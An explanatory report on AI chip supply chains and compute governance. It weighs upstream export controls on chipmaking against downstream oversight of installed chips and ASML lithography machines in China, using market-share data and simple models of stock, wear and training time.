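# Chipmaking Chokepoints and Data-Center Oversight: What Control of New AI Chips Can and Cannot Govern

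## How AI chips are made and the two sides of the argument

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, can take tens of thousands of these chips, wired together in a data center. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. It depends on ASML, a Dutch company, for the machines that print the finest circuits, and on SK hynix, Samsung and Micron for the memory that sits beside each processor.

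Each of these dependencies is a chokepoint, a step in production that one or a few firms control and that others cannot soon replace. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit the AI chips that China can buy. AI governance researchers have argued that governments could use them for much more, even to decide who may build very powerful AI systems. This is upstream control, meaning control over making and selling chips, their components and the machines that make them. Downstream oversight means rules and checks on who uses installed chips, where, and for what.

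The dispute between the two sides depends on the difference between the flow of new AI chips and the stock of existing ones. The flow is the new chips that makers deliver in a given period, and upstream control acts on it directly. The stock is every AI chip already delivered that can still work, wherever it is. Someone who already has chips can keep using them without anything further from TSMC or ASML.

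### From a design to a data center

Most figures in the table below come from Akimitsu (2026), who compiled market shares for the whole chain in *Artificial Intelligence*. The share for chip design comes from *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing hardware. The shares for fabrication come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). The row for older lithography machines is the least reliable because its source, Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, uses data from about 2021.

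| Step | Leading firms | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | over 66% of AI computing capacity in use | Q4 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | 74% together | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Lithography machines, newest type (EUV) | ASML | 100% | July 2026 | Akimitsu |
| Lithography machines, best older type (immersion DUV) | ASML, Nikon | 91% and 9% | about 2021 | Lin |
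| Fabrication for other companies, all chips | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | 72.5%, 5.9% and 5.4% of revenue | Q2 2026 | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, with Samsung and Micron | about 57% for SK hynix, 100% together | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud services, all kinds | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% together | 2025 | Akimitsu |

A chip starts as a design file that specifies where billions of transistors go and how they connect. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design AI chips, and most of them own no chip factory. Nvidia sold about half of all units up to late 2025, but its share of computing capacity is higher because its chips are faster on average. Akimitsu puts a single firm's share of accelerators at 86%, but that figure rests on unspecified analyst estimates, whereas Epoch AI's lower figure includes the chips that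 Google keeps for its own data centers. Broadcom, Google's partner in chip design, shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Chip designers use specialized software, nearly all of it American, but controls are still difficult to apply at the design stage. As Lin points out, software and intellectual property move between countries more easily than heavy equipment does, and firms in China, South Korea and Europe design their own chips.

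The design then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. There, a lithography machine projects the pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines etch away material along the printed lines and deposit new layers. The wafer goes through these steps dozens of times before a saw cuts it into dies, the individual pieces of silicon that do the computing. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer detail. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometers and can print very fine layers in one pass. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the best of which use light of 193 nanometers, can approach this detail only by printing a layer several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips. DUV machines can still make advanced chips. Lin cites reports that SMIC, a Chinese foundry, used them to make an advanced phone chip for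 Huawei. The Dutch and Japanese governments restrict exports of EUV machines and some DUV machines.

A chip factory, or fab, needs other specialized tools besides ASML's lithography machines. In Lin's data, two US firms, Applied Materials and Lam Research, made 91% of one main class of deposition tools and 84% of one main class of etching tools. Two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96% of the machines that handle the light-sensitive coating. A country that wanted to make frontier chips by itself would have to replace all of these suppliers as well as ASML.

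TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. TrendForce's 72.5% covers all contract manufacturing, including chips for phones and laptops. In *Foundry 2.0*, a forecast from the market researcher IDC, Zeng (2026) expected only 44% for 2026, using a wider definition that includes companies that manufacture their own designs. Neither figure is specific to AI chips. Epoch AI finds that TSMC makes nearly all of those, the main exception being Huawei's, which come from a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. The familiar claim that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips appears in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, but the figure comes from a 2024 magazine article. Akimitsu's similar figure of 92% for Taiwan dates from 2021.

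A processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, right beside the processor. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip. SK hynix still had the largest HBM share in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). Samsung led the overall DRAM market in the third quarter with 38%, followed by SK hynix with 29%, Micron with 21% and the Chinese firm CXMT with 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Analysts expect CXMT's recent sale of shares to help pay for HBM production.

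Packaging joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), sets them side by side on a base with very dense wiring, so that they work as one chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* shows that packaging was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. Packaging and HBM are also better places than fabrication to control or count AI chips. Fabs print AI chips on the same lines as phone chips, whereas Epoch AI estimates that four AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025. A regulator who tracked packaging and HBM would therefore see most of the flow of leading AI chips and very few other products.

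Companies such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro then build the chips into servers. A typical Nvidia server of the H100 generation holds eight chips and draws about 10 kilowatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components*, a working system also needs host processors, network switches, storage, cooling, power supply and a building. None of this requires anything like an EUV machine, and no single firm could stop the supply of servers by refusing to build them. The servers are then installed in data centers, whose owners either use the chips or rent them out.

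Akimitsu measures concentration at each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and US competition authorities call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174, but concentration drops at about the point where chips go into use, with cloud services scoring 1,410.

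### The argument for upstream control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power, or compute, has four properties that might make hardware a better means of governing AI than data, algorithms or finished models.

Computing power is detectable because large-scale AI takes thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and a site of that kind needs permits and a grid connection, though some sites could still be hidden underground or inside another industrial plant. Computing power is also excludable, because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and each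 model of chip has a known speed. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, so there are few places at which to count chips or restrict access to them.

From these properties, and from the market shares above, one can build the argument for upstream control:

1. Nobody can develop frontier AI without large numbers of AI chips.
2. Very few firms make these chips, their memory and the machines behind them, and newcomers need years to replace any of them.
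3. The governments with authority over those firms, chiefly those of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, can act together.
4. Therefore these governments can refuse new computing capacity to almost anyone in the world, or attach conditions to it.

The claim that frontier AI needs many chips is well supported for training. In the data that Sastry and colleagues use, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years, and more compute reliably brought better performance. But Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and then run on a cluster of only a few. Barnett also cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Denying someone chips is therefore a much more reliable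 way to keep them from frontier capabilities than from capabilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier.

AI chips have few makers, and CNAS estimates that a new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Memory had more than twenty significant producers in the 1990s and has three main ones today, because repeated slumps bankrupted the rest, and the survivors are wary of overbuilding. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its advanced processes was about three times its capacity. In such a shortage, a seller loses little by refusing a sale. When regulatory uncertainty held up sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity to a newer chip that American firms had already ordered.

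TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both released devices made on 2-nanometer processes, the newest generation, before TSMC did. Those devices were processors for laptops and phones, and Intel and Samsung could reduce TSMC's dominance without weakening the argument, because the US and South Korean governments have authority over them. Competition from SMIC and CXMT would weaken it, because the governments in the third premise have no authority over those two companies.

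That those governments can act together is, in my judgement-free terms of law, partly a matter of statute.

US law already supplies part of the coordination through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a product made abroad can need a US export license if it is bound for a destination or company the rule covers and either certain US technology or software went directly into making it or the plant that made it relies on equipment derived from such technology. Practically every advanced fab uses American design software and American tools, so Taiwanese chips and Korean memory can fall under US law without entering the United States.

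Even with the rule, the United States needs its allies, because American officials cannot inspect a Dutch or Korean factory without the host government's help. The rule also does not address the chokepoints that China controls. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, and Akimitsu recounts that Beijing began requiring export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Gallium is a tiny part of a chip's cost, so a higher price hardly matters, but a fab cannot make a product if it cannot get one of the inputs. Of the three premises, joint action by governments is the one that politics could undo fastest.

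### The objection

Critics of relying on upstream control can grant all of this. Their argument starts after the sale:

1. A chip, once sold, works for years without its maker's consent.
2. People in another country can use it over a network.
3. Knowing where a chip was delivered does not show what it computes.
4. Therefore control of supply governs who receives new chips, and leaves open what anyone does with the chips already installed.

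For leading AI chips from Nvidia's V100 onward, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. This understates how long chips stay useful, because a chip too slow for frontier training can still run models or train smaller ones. Older hardware also remains in demand. CNAS reports that renting an H100, a chip Nvidia brought to market in 2023, cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, and that Meta was extending the planned life of some older data centers because it could not get new servers quickly enough. A shortage of new chips gives more power to those who control the supply, but it also makes existing chips more valuable to their owners.

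The point about networks follows from an argument Sastry and colleagues make for hardware controls. Most users of AI chips rent them remotely from a cloud company, and whoever has the chip decides who can use it. Before delivery, that is the maker or the seller. Afterwards, it is the owner of the data center, who may rent to a customer on another continent. Upstream control gets much of its force from excludability, the ability to keep others from using the chips, and this ability passes to the buyer with the chip. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips abroad addresses this gap.

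Sastry and colleagues also concede that finding a data center does not reveal which models run in it. Learning that would require the owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy problems, and to distinguish AI work from other work on the same site.

Some of the clearest statements of these limits come from advocates of chip controls. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how governments could halt dangerous AI development. Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep the supply chain concentrated, but judges that following new production is "considerably easier than tracking existing chips that have already been sold and distributed." Smuggled chips may leave no records, states may hide chips at military sites, and a government that is honest about its own stock still has to convince its rivals.

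Barnett's paper also contains two replies to the objection. The first is that most of the world's AI computing power sits in a fairly small number of large data centers, so most of it is easier to find than the number of chips would suggest. The remaining chips could still matter, even as a small share of the total, if enough of them go untracked for a dangerous training run. The second reply is that sellers can build a condition into a chip before it leaves the factory. Barnett proposes that new chips should have to prove their location in order to function. This condition would still apply after the sale, but it would not cover chips already delivered.

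Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that pace holds, today's chips will soon be a small part of the total stock. That weakens the objection to upstream control only if governments attach conditions to the new chips in the meantime. Otherwise, the stock of chips without conditions will keep growing.

### Who gets a chip, where it is, and what it computes

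"Control of AI chips" can mean control over who gets a chip, where the chip is, or what it computes, and the two sides talk past each other when they don't separate these meanings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats the last two separately because they require different methods. To locate chips, inspectors can count them on site and install cameras, or the chips can report their own position. To check that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, inspectors need evidence such as logs of each chip's activity and a partial repeat of the declared computations on trusted machines. Another option is to limit the data links between groups of chips, so that they can run models for users but cannot train a large model together.

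A small calculation shows how far a count of chips goes. Researchers measure training runs in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 of them per second in a format common in training. Suppose that 10,000 H100s run for 90 days, about 7.8 million seconds, at 40% of their top speed:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

This is the most training the cluster could have done in that time at the assumed efficiency. If the owner has no other chips and no partner elsewhere, a regulator can rule out a larger training run. But the count would be the same if the 10,000 chips had spent the 90 days answering customers' questions instead.

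Upstream control is strongest over who gets chips, as long as there are few makers and their governments agree. It also provides a starting point for tracking where chips are, because the first delivery is recorded. Scher and Thiergart want to register chips as they leave the factory and then monitor them, which they consider more promising than searching for secret data centers. Supply records alone can't show what chips compute, and at most give an upper limit on how much computing they can do. Scher and Thiergart wrote in late 2024 that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed still needed years of research, though inspectors with physical access to a data center could often make up for missing technology. That access depends on the data center's owner and the host country's government, and neither ASML nor TSMC can grant it.

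## How much computing power is already installed

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI. Some of those chips still lacked a server, a building or a power connection. Assuming a three-month gap between sale and first use, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running.

The total is much higher by now. If sales in 2026 followed the growth trend described below, the stock at the end of 2026 would be between 45 and 55 million H100-equivalents. That range is a rough extrapolation from the 2025 figures, not an estimate by Epoch AI, which last updated its sales data on 24 November 2026. 20 million is therefore the safer starting point for calculations.

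### How the estimate works

Most chip companies don't publish how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its Nvidia count starts from the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for AI computing. Epoch AI divides that revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives say about the mix, and then divides each part by an estimated average price. The estimates can be compared with figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in late 2025. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China, and his figures for the newer Blackwell generation imply 3 million. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell, which is good agreement for a method that relies on press reports for its prices.

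The evidence for other companies is thinner. Epoch AI infers Google's purchases from Broadcom's statements about its AI revenue and a model of what a TPU costs to make. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. It has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon's chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most of its 90% confidence intervals is about twice the low end. Independent errors for different chips would partly cancel in the world total, but an error in the prices it assumes for Nvidia's chips would not, because Nvidia accounts for most of the capacity. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records one such error, a bug that set Nvidia's 2024 and 2025 prices higher than intended and so lowered the estimated number of chips.

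Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. One Nvidia B200, from the Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s. The H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market to comply with export controls, counts as about 0.15. These ratios come from specification sheets, and actual performance depends on the workload. Epoch AI also measures chips with an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, both of which matter for running AI agents. By that index, world capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Old chips therefore make up a smaller share of the world's capacity to run agents than of its total H100-equivalents.

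The count leaves out chips sold before 2022, chips from smaller manufacturers, and gaming processors, which some AI practitioners use. It also doesn't subtract chips that have broken or been scrapped, but this probably inflates the total only slightly because the stock is very young. The quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026 add up to about 6.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, so roughly two thirds of the 20 million were less than a year old at the end of 2025. Chips sold in 2022 and 2023 come to about 1.6 million, so the total would be only 8% lower even if all of them had stopped working.

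The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's customers were buying their first H100s after the release of ChatGPT. An older Epoch AI figure of 3.3 times a year includes that surge because it covers the whole period since 2022. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from its newest generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

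### Who holds the stock

About 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI derived these shares from customs records. Ownership is similarly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The 72% and 71% figures are close by coincidence, because American cloud companies also build data centers abroad and other companies own some of the chips in the United States.

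Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of those were its own TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share held by Chinese companies at just over 5%, less than that of any one of the four largest American owners. That share is lower than the 10% for China as a country partly because the count by owner leaves out smuggled chips.

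Ownership does not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had access to fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, at most a quarter of the total then running. The rest included chips used by Google's and Meta's own laboratories, by systems that choose advertisements and posts, and by many other cloud customers. A government that monitored only those three developers would miss most of the world's AI computing.

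This concentration weakens the objection to upstream control. Owners of installed chips no longer need the maker's consent, but most of the stock belongs to five American companies, which cannot easily hide their data centers and which the US government can regulate directly. A single law could cover more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power, including every old chip in that share. The installed stock therefore seems much more manageable than its size of 20 million H100-equivalents suggests.

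But a law of that kind would be downstream oversight, applied through the owners of data centers without any help from ASML, TSMC or the memory makers. Concentrated ownership is therefore good evidence that installed chips can be governed, but it doesn't show that control of supply can govern them. The argument from concentration also leaves out the 29% of installed computing power that other owners hold. That share was about 5.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, spread over smaller cloud companies, AI developers, Chinese firms and many others.

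### How quickly new chips outweigh old ones

A simple model shows when the growth of the stock makes old chips unimportant. Suppose that governments attach enforceable conditions to every AI chip sold from today, and that no chip sold earlier is under any conditions. Call the first group governed and the second ungoverned. If S is today's stock and N(t) is everything sold in the next t years, both in H100-equivalents, the ungoverned share after t years is:

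u(t) = S / (S + N(t))

If the total stock keeps growing 2.5 times a year, then S + N(t) = S × 2.5^t, and the share is:

u(t) = 1 / 2.5^t

To work out what happens if sales stay at today's rate, one needs that rate. A stock that grows smoothly by a factor of 2.5 a year is growing, at any given moment, by ln(2.5) ≈ 0.92 times its own size per year. This fits the data well. In the third quarter of 2025, companies sold about 3.9 million H100-equivalents, or 15.6 million at an annual rate, and the stock at the end of that quarter was about 16.5 million, a ratio of 0.94. If governments then allow a fraction f of today's rate, the share is:

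u(t) = 1 / (1 + 0.92 × f × t)

Here f = 1 means that sales stay where they are, and f = 0 means that production stops.

| Sales of new chips | Ungoverned share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing, so that the stock grows 2.5 times a year | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| Stay at today's rate | 52% | 35% | 27% |
| Fall to a tenth of today's rate | 92% | 85% | 78% |
| Stop | 100% | 100% | 100% |

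The stricter the limit on new chips, the more the old ones matter. If a government allows ordinary commercial growth but attaches conditions to new chips, it can expect ungoverned chips to become a small minority within three years. Upstream control is least effective against old chips when a government closes the fabs to halt AI development, the most ambitious use of such control, because the old chips then remain the entire supply.

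The amount of ungoverned computing power is S in every row and at every date; new chips reduce only its share of the total. If control started at the end of 2025, there would still be 20 million ungoverned H100-equivalents three years later, whether they were 6% of the world's total or all of it. As long as the stock grows at its present pace, each year that governments wait multiplies the ungoverned amount by about 2.5.

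The model assumes that conditions on new chips work perfectly from the first day, with no smuggling and no way to disable the conditions, which is too favorable to upstream control. It also assumes that nobody ever governs old chips, which is too pessimistic because the five large companies hold 71% of them. If a law on data centers covered that 71%, the ungoverned share after three years of continued growth would drop from 6% to about 2%. The model also compares chips only by peak speed and doesn't account for chips that break.

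### Wear and obsolescence

One public record of failures comes from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 models. Over 54 days, a cluster of 16,384 H100s had about 220 unplanned interruptions that Meta traced to a faulty processor or to its memory. Scaled up to a year, this is:

220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

If every such interruption meant the loss of a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail each year. The true rate for this cluster was probably lower, since a restart or repair can bring a chip back. But the chips were fairly new and were observed for less than two months, so the figure is weak evidence of how often chips fail in their fifth or sixth year.

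If a constant 9% of the remaining chips fail each year, about 75% (0.91^3) still work after three years and 57% after six. Losing half takes more than seven years. Wear would therefore reduce the ungoverned stock slowly, from 20 million H100-equivalents to about 15 million in three years. If production keeps growing, accounting for wear lowers the ungoverned share after three years from about 6% to about 5%. If production stops, all the chips still working are ungoverned.

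The lifespan of AI chips is disputed. The usual estimates are three years and six years, which Epoch AI uses as the ends of its range for a typical lifespan. Part of the dispute is about accounting, because a firm that spreads a chip's price over six years reports a lower annual cost than one that spreads it over three. The case for three years is mostly economic. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% a year. The B200 does roughly three times as much computing per watt as the A100 of 2020. An owner with a fixed supply of electricity may therefore earn more by replacing a working chip with a new one.

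This reasoning holds only while new chips are for sale. An owner who cannot buy a replacement has no reason to scrap an old chip that still runs, and the rise in H100 rents during the 2026 shortage is early evidence of this. For a country under export controls, or for everyone if production stopped, the physical failure rate is a better guide to how long chips will stay in use than the replacement cycle of a wealthy cloud company. I expect strict limits on new chips to lengthen the working life of old ones, which is another reason the ungoverned stock would shrink slowly when governments most wanted it to shrink.

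Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years from a chip's release to its last frontier model, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was published. The median rests on only five designs. It excludes any design used for a frontier model in the previous seven months, since developers might still use it for another. It also measures from the design's release, not from when a customer buys the chip. Nvidia began shipping H100s in late 2022 and was still selling chips of that generation in late 2025, so the last buyers could expect much less than 3.9 years at the frontier. Designs can last longer outside the frontier. Developers trained notable models on one design for 6.5 years.

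### From chips to training runs

Whether a leftover stock of old chips is dangerous depends on what its owners could do with it. The calculation that gave the most training a cluster can do in 90 days also gives, turned round, the time that a run of known size takes:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With 100,000 H100s at 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40% utilization, the same run takes:

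5 × 10^26 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 145 days

With 10,000 H100s, such a run takes about four years, or about five if 9% of the chips fail each year and the owner cannot replace them. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones could cut these times by up to half. A developer with 10,000 H100s would still be far from repeating the run on a useful schedule, while one with 100,000 could do it in months.

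An ungoverned share of 6% is less reassuring than it seems, because a large cluster needs only a small fraction of the stock. A cluster of 100,000 H100s was 0.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents installed at the end of 2025. If all of that stock stayed ungoverned, it would contain enough chips for 200 such clusters, regardless of how many governed chips were added.

However, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Three more years at that pace would make the largest run 125 times bigger, and 100,000 H100s would take about 50 years to complete it. Old chips' falling share of total computing power is good news for anyone worried that a rival will pull ahead. But if the concern is a fixed level of capability, such as a model that can help make a weapon, the amount of computing power in those chips matters more than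 their share, and each year less of it is needed to reach that level.

All of this assumes the chips are in one place. During training, each chip works out corrections to the model from its own portion of the data, and the chips must combine their corrections before the next step. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and two sites exchange a two-byte correction for each one after every step. That is 2 terabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the computing in each step takes 20 seconds, the chips spend almost 99% of their time waiting. A connection a hundred times faster shortens the exchange to 16 seconds, so the chips can work more than half of the time. A large cloud company can lay such fiber between its own sites, but someone with chips hidden in a dozen warehouses would struggle to do so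 unnoticed. Some distributed training methods reduce the problem by exchanging data less often.

Networking equipment, the cables and switches that join chips together, made up about 18% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in one recent quarter. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), based on a dataset of more than 500 systems, attributes the growth in training compute mainly to larger single systems, the biggest of which now have over 100,000 chips. xAI's Colossus 1 became the first data center to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data center has since doubled every seven months. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and could finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in three weeks.

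Scattering chips across many sites is much less of a handicap for running a finished model than for training one. Each site can hold its own copy and serve its own users without exchanging corrections with the others. Ten thousand H100s spread across a hundred buildings would make a very poor training cluster, but they could run many copies of a model trained elsewhere.

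## ASML's lithography machines in Chinese factories

As with chips, governments can cut off the flow of new lithography machines from ASML to China, but Chinese chipmakers can keep printing wafers with the stock they already own. An installed machine is in one way more worrying than an installed chip, because it keeps producing new chips, but it is also easier to govern because it needs regular help from its manufacturer.

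### The bans on new machines

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The Dutch government withheld the license for a sale in 2019, and ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

The limits on DUV machines came later and are looser. The United States restricted equipment for advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022. From 2023 the Dutch government required a license for ASML's better immersion DUV machines, which focus the light more sharply by passing it through a layer of water. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* notes that the Dutch rules still let Chinese buyers get one capable model, the NXT:1980Di. Some of the limits also apply only to named companies, and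 the US House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* reports that Chinese firms have been using this gap to buy advanced DUV machines aggressively.

A blacklist of named companies is easy to get around. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) described two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. The United States had blacklisted the building that made advanced chips, but the other could import equipment because it officially made older ones. They estimated that a network of fabs tied to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. They advised treating all fabs in China as one, on the assumption that nobody can control how a machine is used once it is in the country. Critics of upstream control make the same point about chips.

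The AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, puts the number of machines in China at over 300. Both estimates could be right, since the first covers four years of imports and the second covers all the machines in place.

### Fine circuits from older machines

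The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light, λ, and on the numerical aperture of its optics, NA, a measure of how wide a cone of light they collect:

half-pitch = k × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern. Engineers can push the factor k down toward 0.25 but no lower. For the best immersion DUV machines, which have a wavelength of 193 nanometers and an aperture of 1.35, the smallest possible half-pitch is about 36 nanometers, or one line every 72 nanometers. For a standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and an aperture of 0.33, it is about 10 nanometers, or one line every 20.

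The densest wires on a 7-nanometer chip repeat about every 40 nanometers. (Process names no longer describe any particular length on the chip.) One DUV exposure can't print wires this dense, so fabs use multipatterning, which builds up one layer in several passes. In the simplest method, the fab prints every second line, etches it, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Another method coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, which leaves two narrow lines in its place, or four if the fab repeats the process.

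TrendForce (2026) reports that exposing a layer several times makes alignment harder and lowers yield, the share of chips that work. Each pattern has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometers, and every pass is another chance to spoil the wafer. Output also falls, because a machine that must expose a layer three times processes only a third as many wafers at that layer, and the extra etching and coating tie up other equipment.

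Low yield hurts AI chips more than phone chips because AI chips are larger. If defects fall at random on a wafer, a common approximation for the yield is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die. Take a phone processor of 1 square centimeter and an AI die of 8, about the size of an H100's. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 90% of the phone processors work and 45% of the AI dies. With 0.3 defects, the phone processors drop only to 74%, but the AI dies drop to 9%. These defect rates are illustrative, and designers do better in practice by switching off broken parts of a die and selling the rest.

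TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reports that SMIC used DUV machines to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor on its newest process. TechInsights expects yields on that process to be too low for data-center AI chips. Patel and colleagues judged in 2024 that SMIC's advanced lines would lose money without subsidies, but that the subsidies were small next to those China has given other industries. Multipatterning therefore limits how many advanced chips China can make more than whether it can make them. There is also a limit to how small the features it produces can be. SMIC has been trying to reach 5 nanometers, apparently without a workable yield, while TSMC now produces at 2.

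*Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes China's 7-nanometer chips to imported DUV machines that Chinese firms stockpiled before the restrictions. A ban on further sales would cap the number of exposures Chinese fabs can make in a year. Output would then stay near its present level, apart from gains in yield and efficiency. China's stock of domestic chips would grow by a similar amount each year while the world's stock multiplied. But the cap would apply to all advanced chips, and phone chips and AI chips are made on the same production lines, so a government that cared enough about AI could raise AI chip output by making fewer phone chips.

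### What the supplier keeps after the sale

ASML's customers depend on it long after delivery. Parts of the laser and the optics wear out, software corrects the alignment from wafer to wafer, and the moving stages need recalibration to stay accurate to a few nanometers. An AI chip, by contrast, has no moving parts and runs for years on software its owner has already installed. If one chip fails, the rest of the cluster can keep running.

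How fast a fab would decline without this help is uncertain. Patel and colleagues predicted that a rule letting the United States block sales and service of any equipment with American content could leave existing fabs "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months." IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives a prediction of 12 to 18 months without servicing before yields degrade.

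The closest thing to a test of these predictions is the memory maker YMTC, which has done better than they would suggest. YMTC had bought roughly half of its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022. It is still in business and is moving toward fabs equipped mostly with Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). But this was only a partial test, because YMTC did not lose all its foreign suppliers at once. The Dutch and Japanese governments had not adopted the American list of restricted companies.

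Chinese firms have other sources of parts and skill. Reuters found older ASML equipment on sale at Chinese auctions as late as October 2025. It also described a team of about 100 recent graduates who take apart and reassemble components of EUV and DUV machines. Their job is to help copy the machines, but people who can rebuild a component can probably also repair one.

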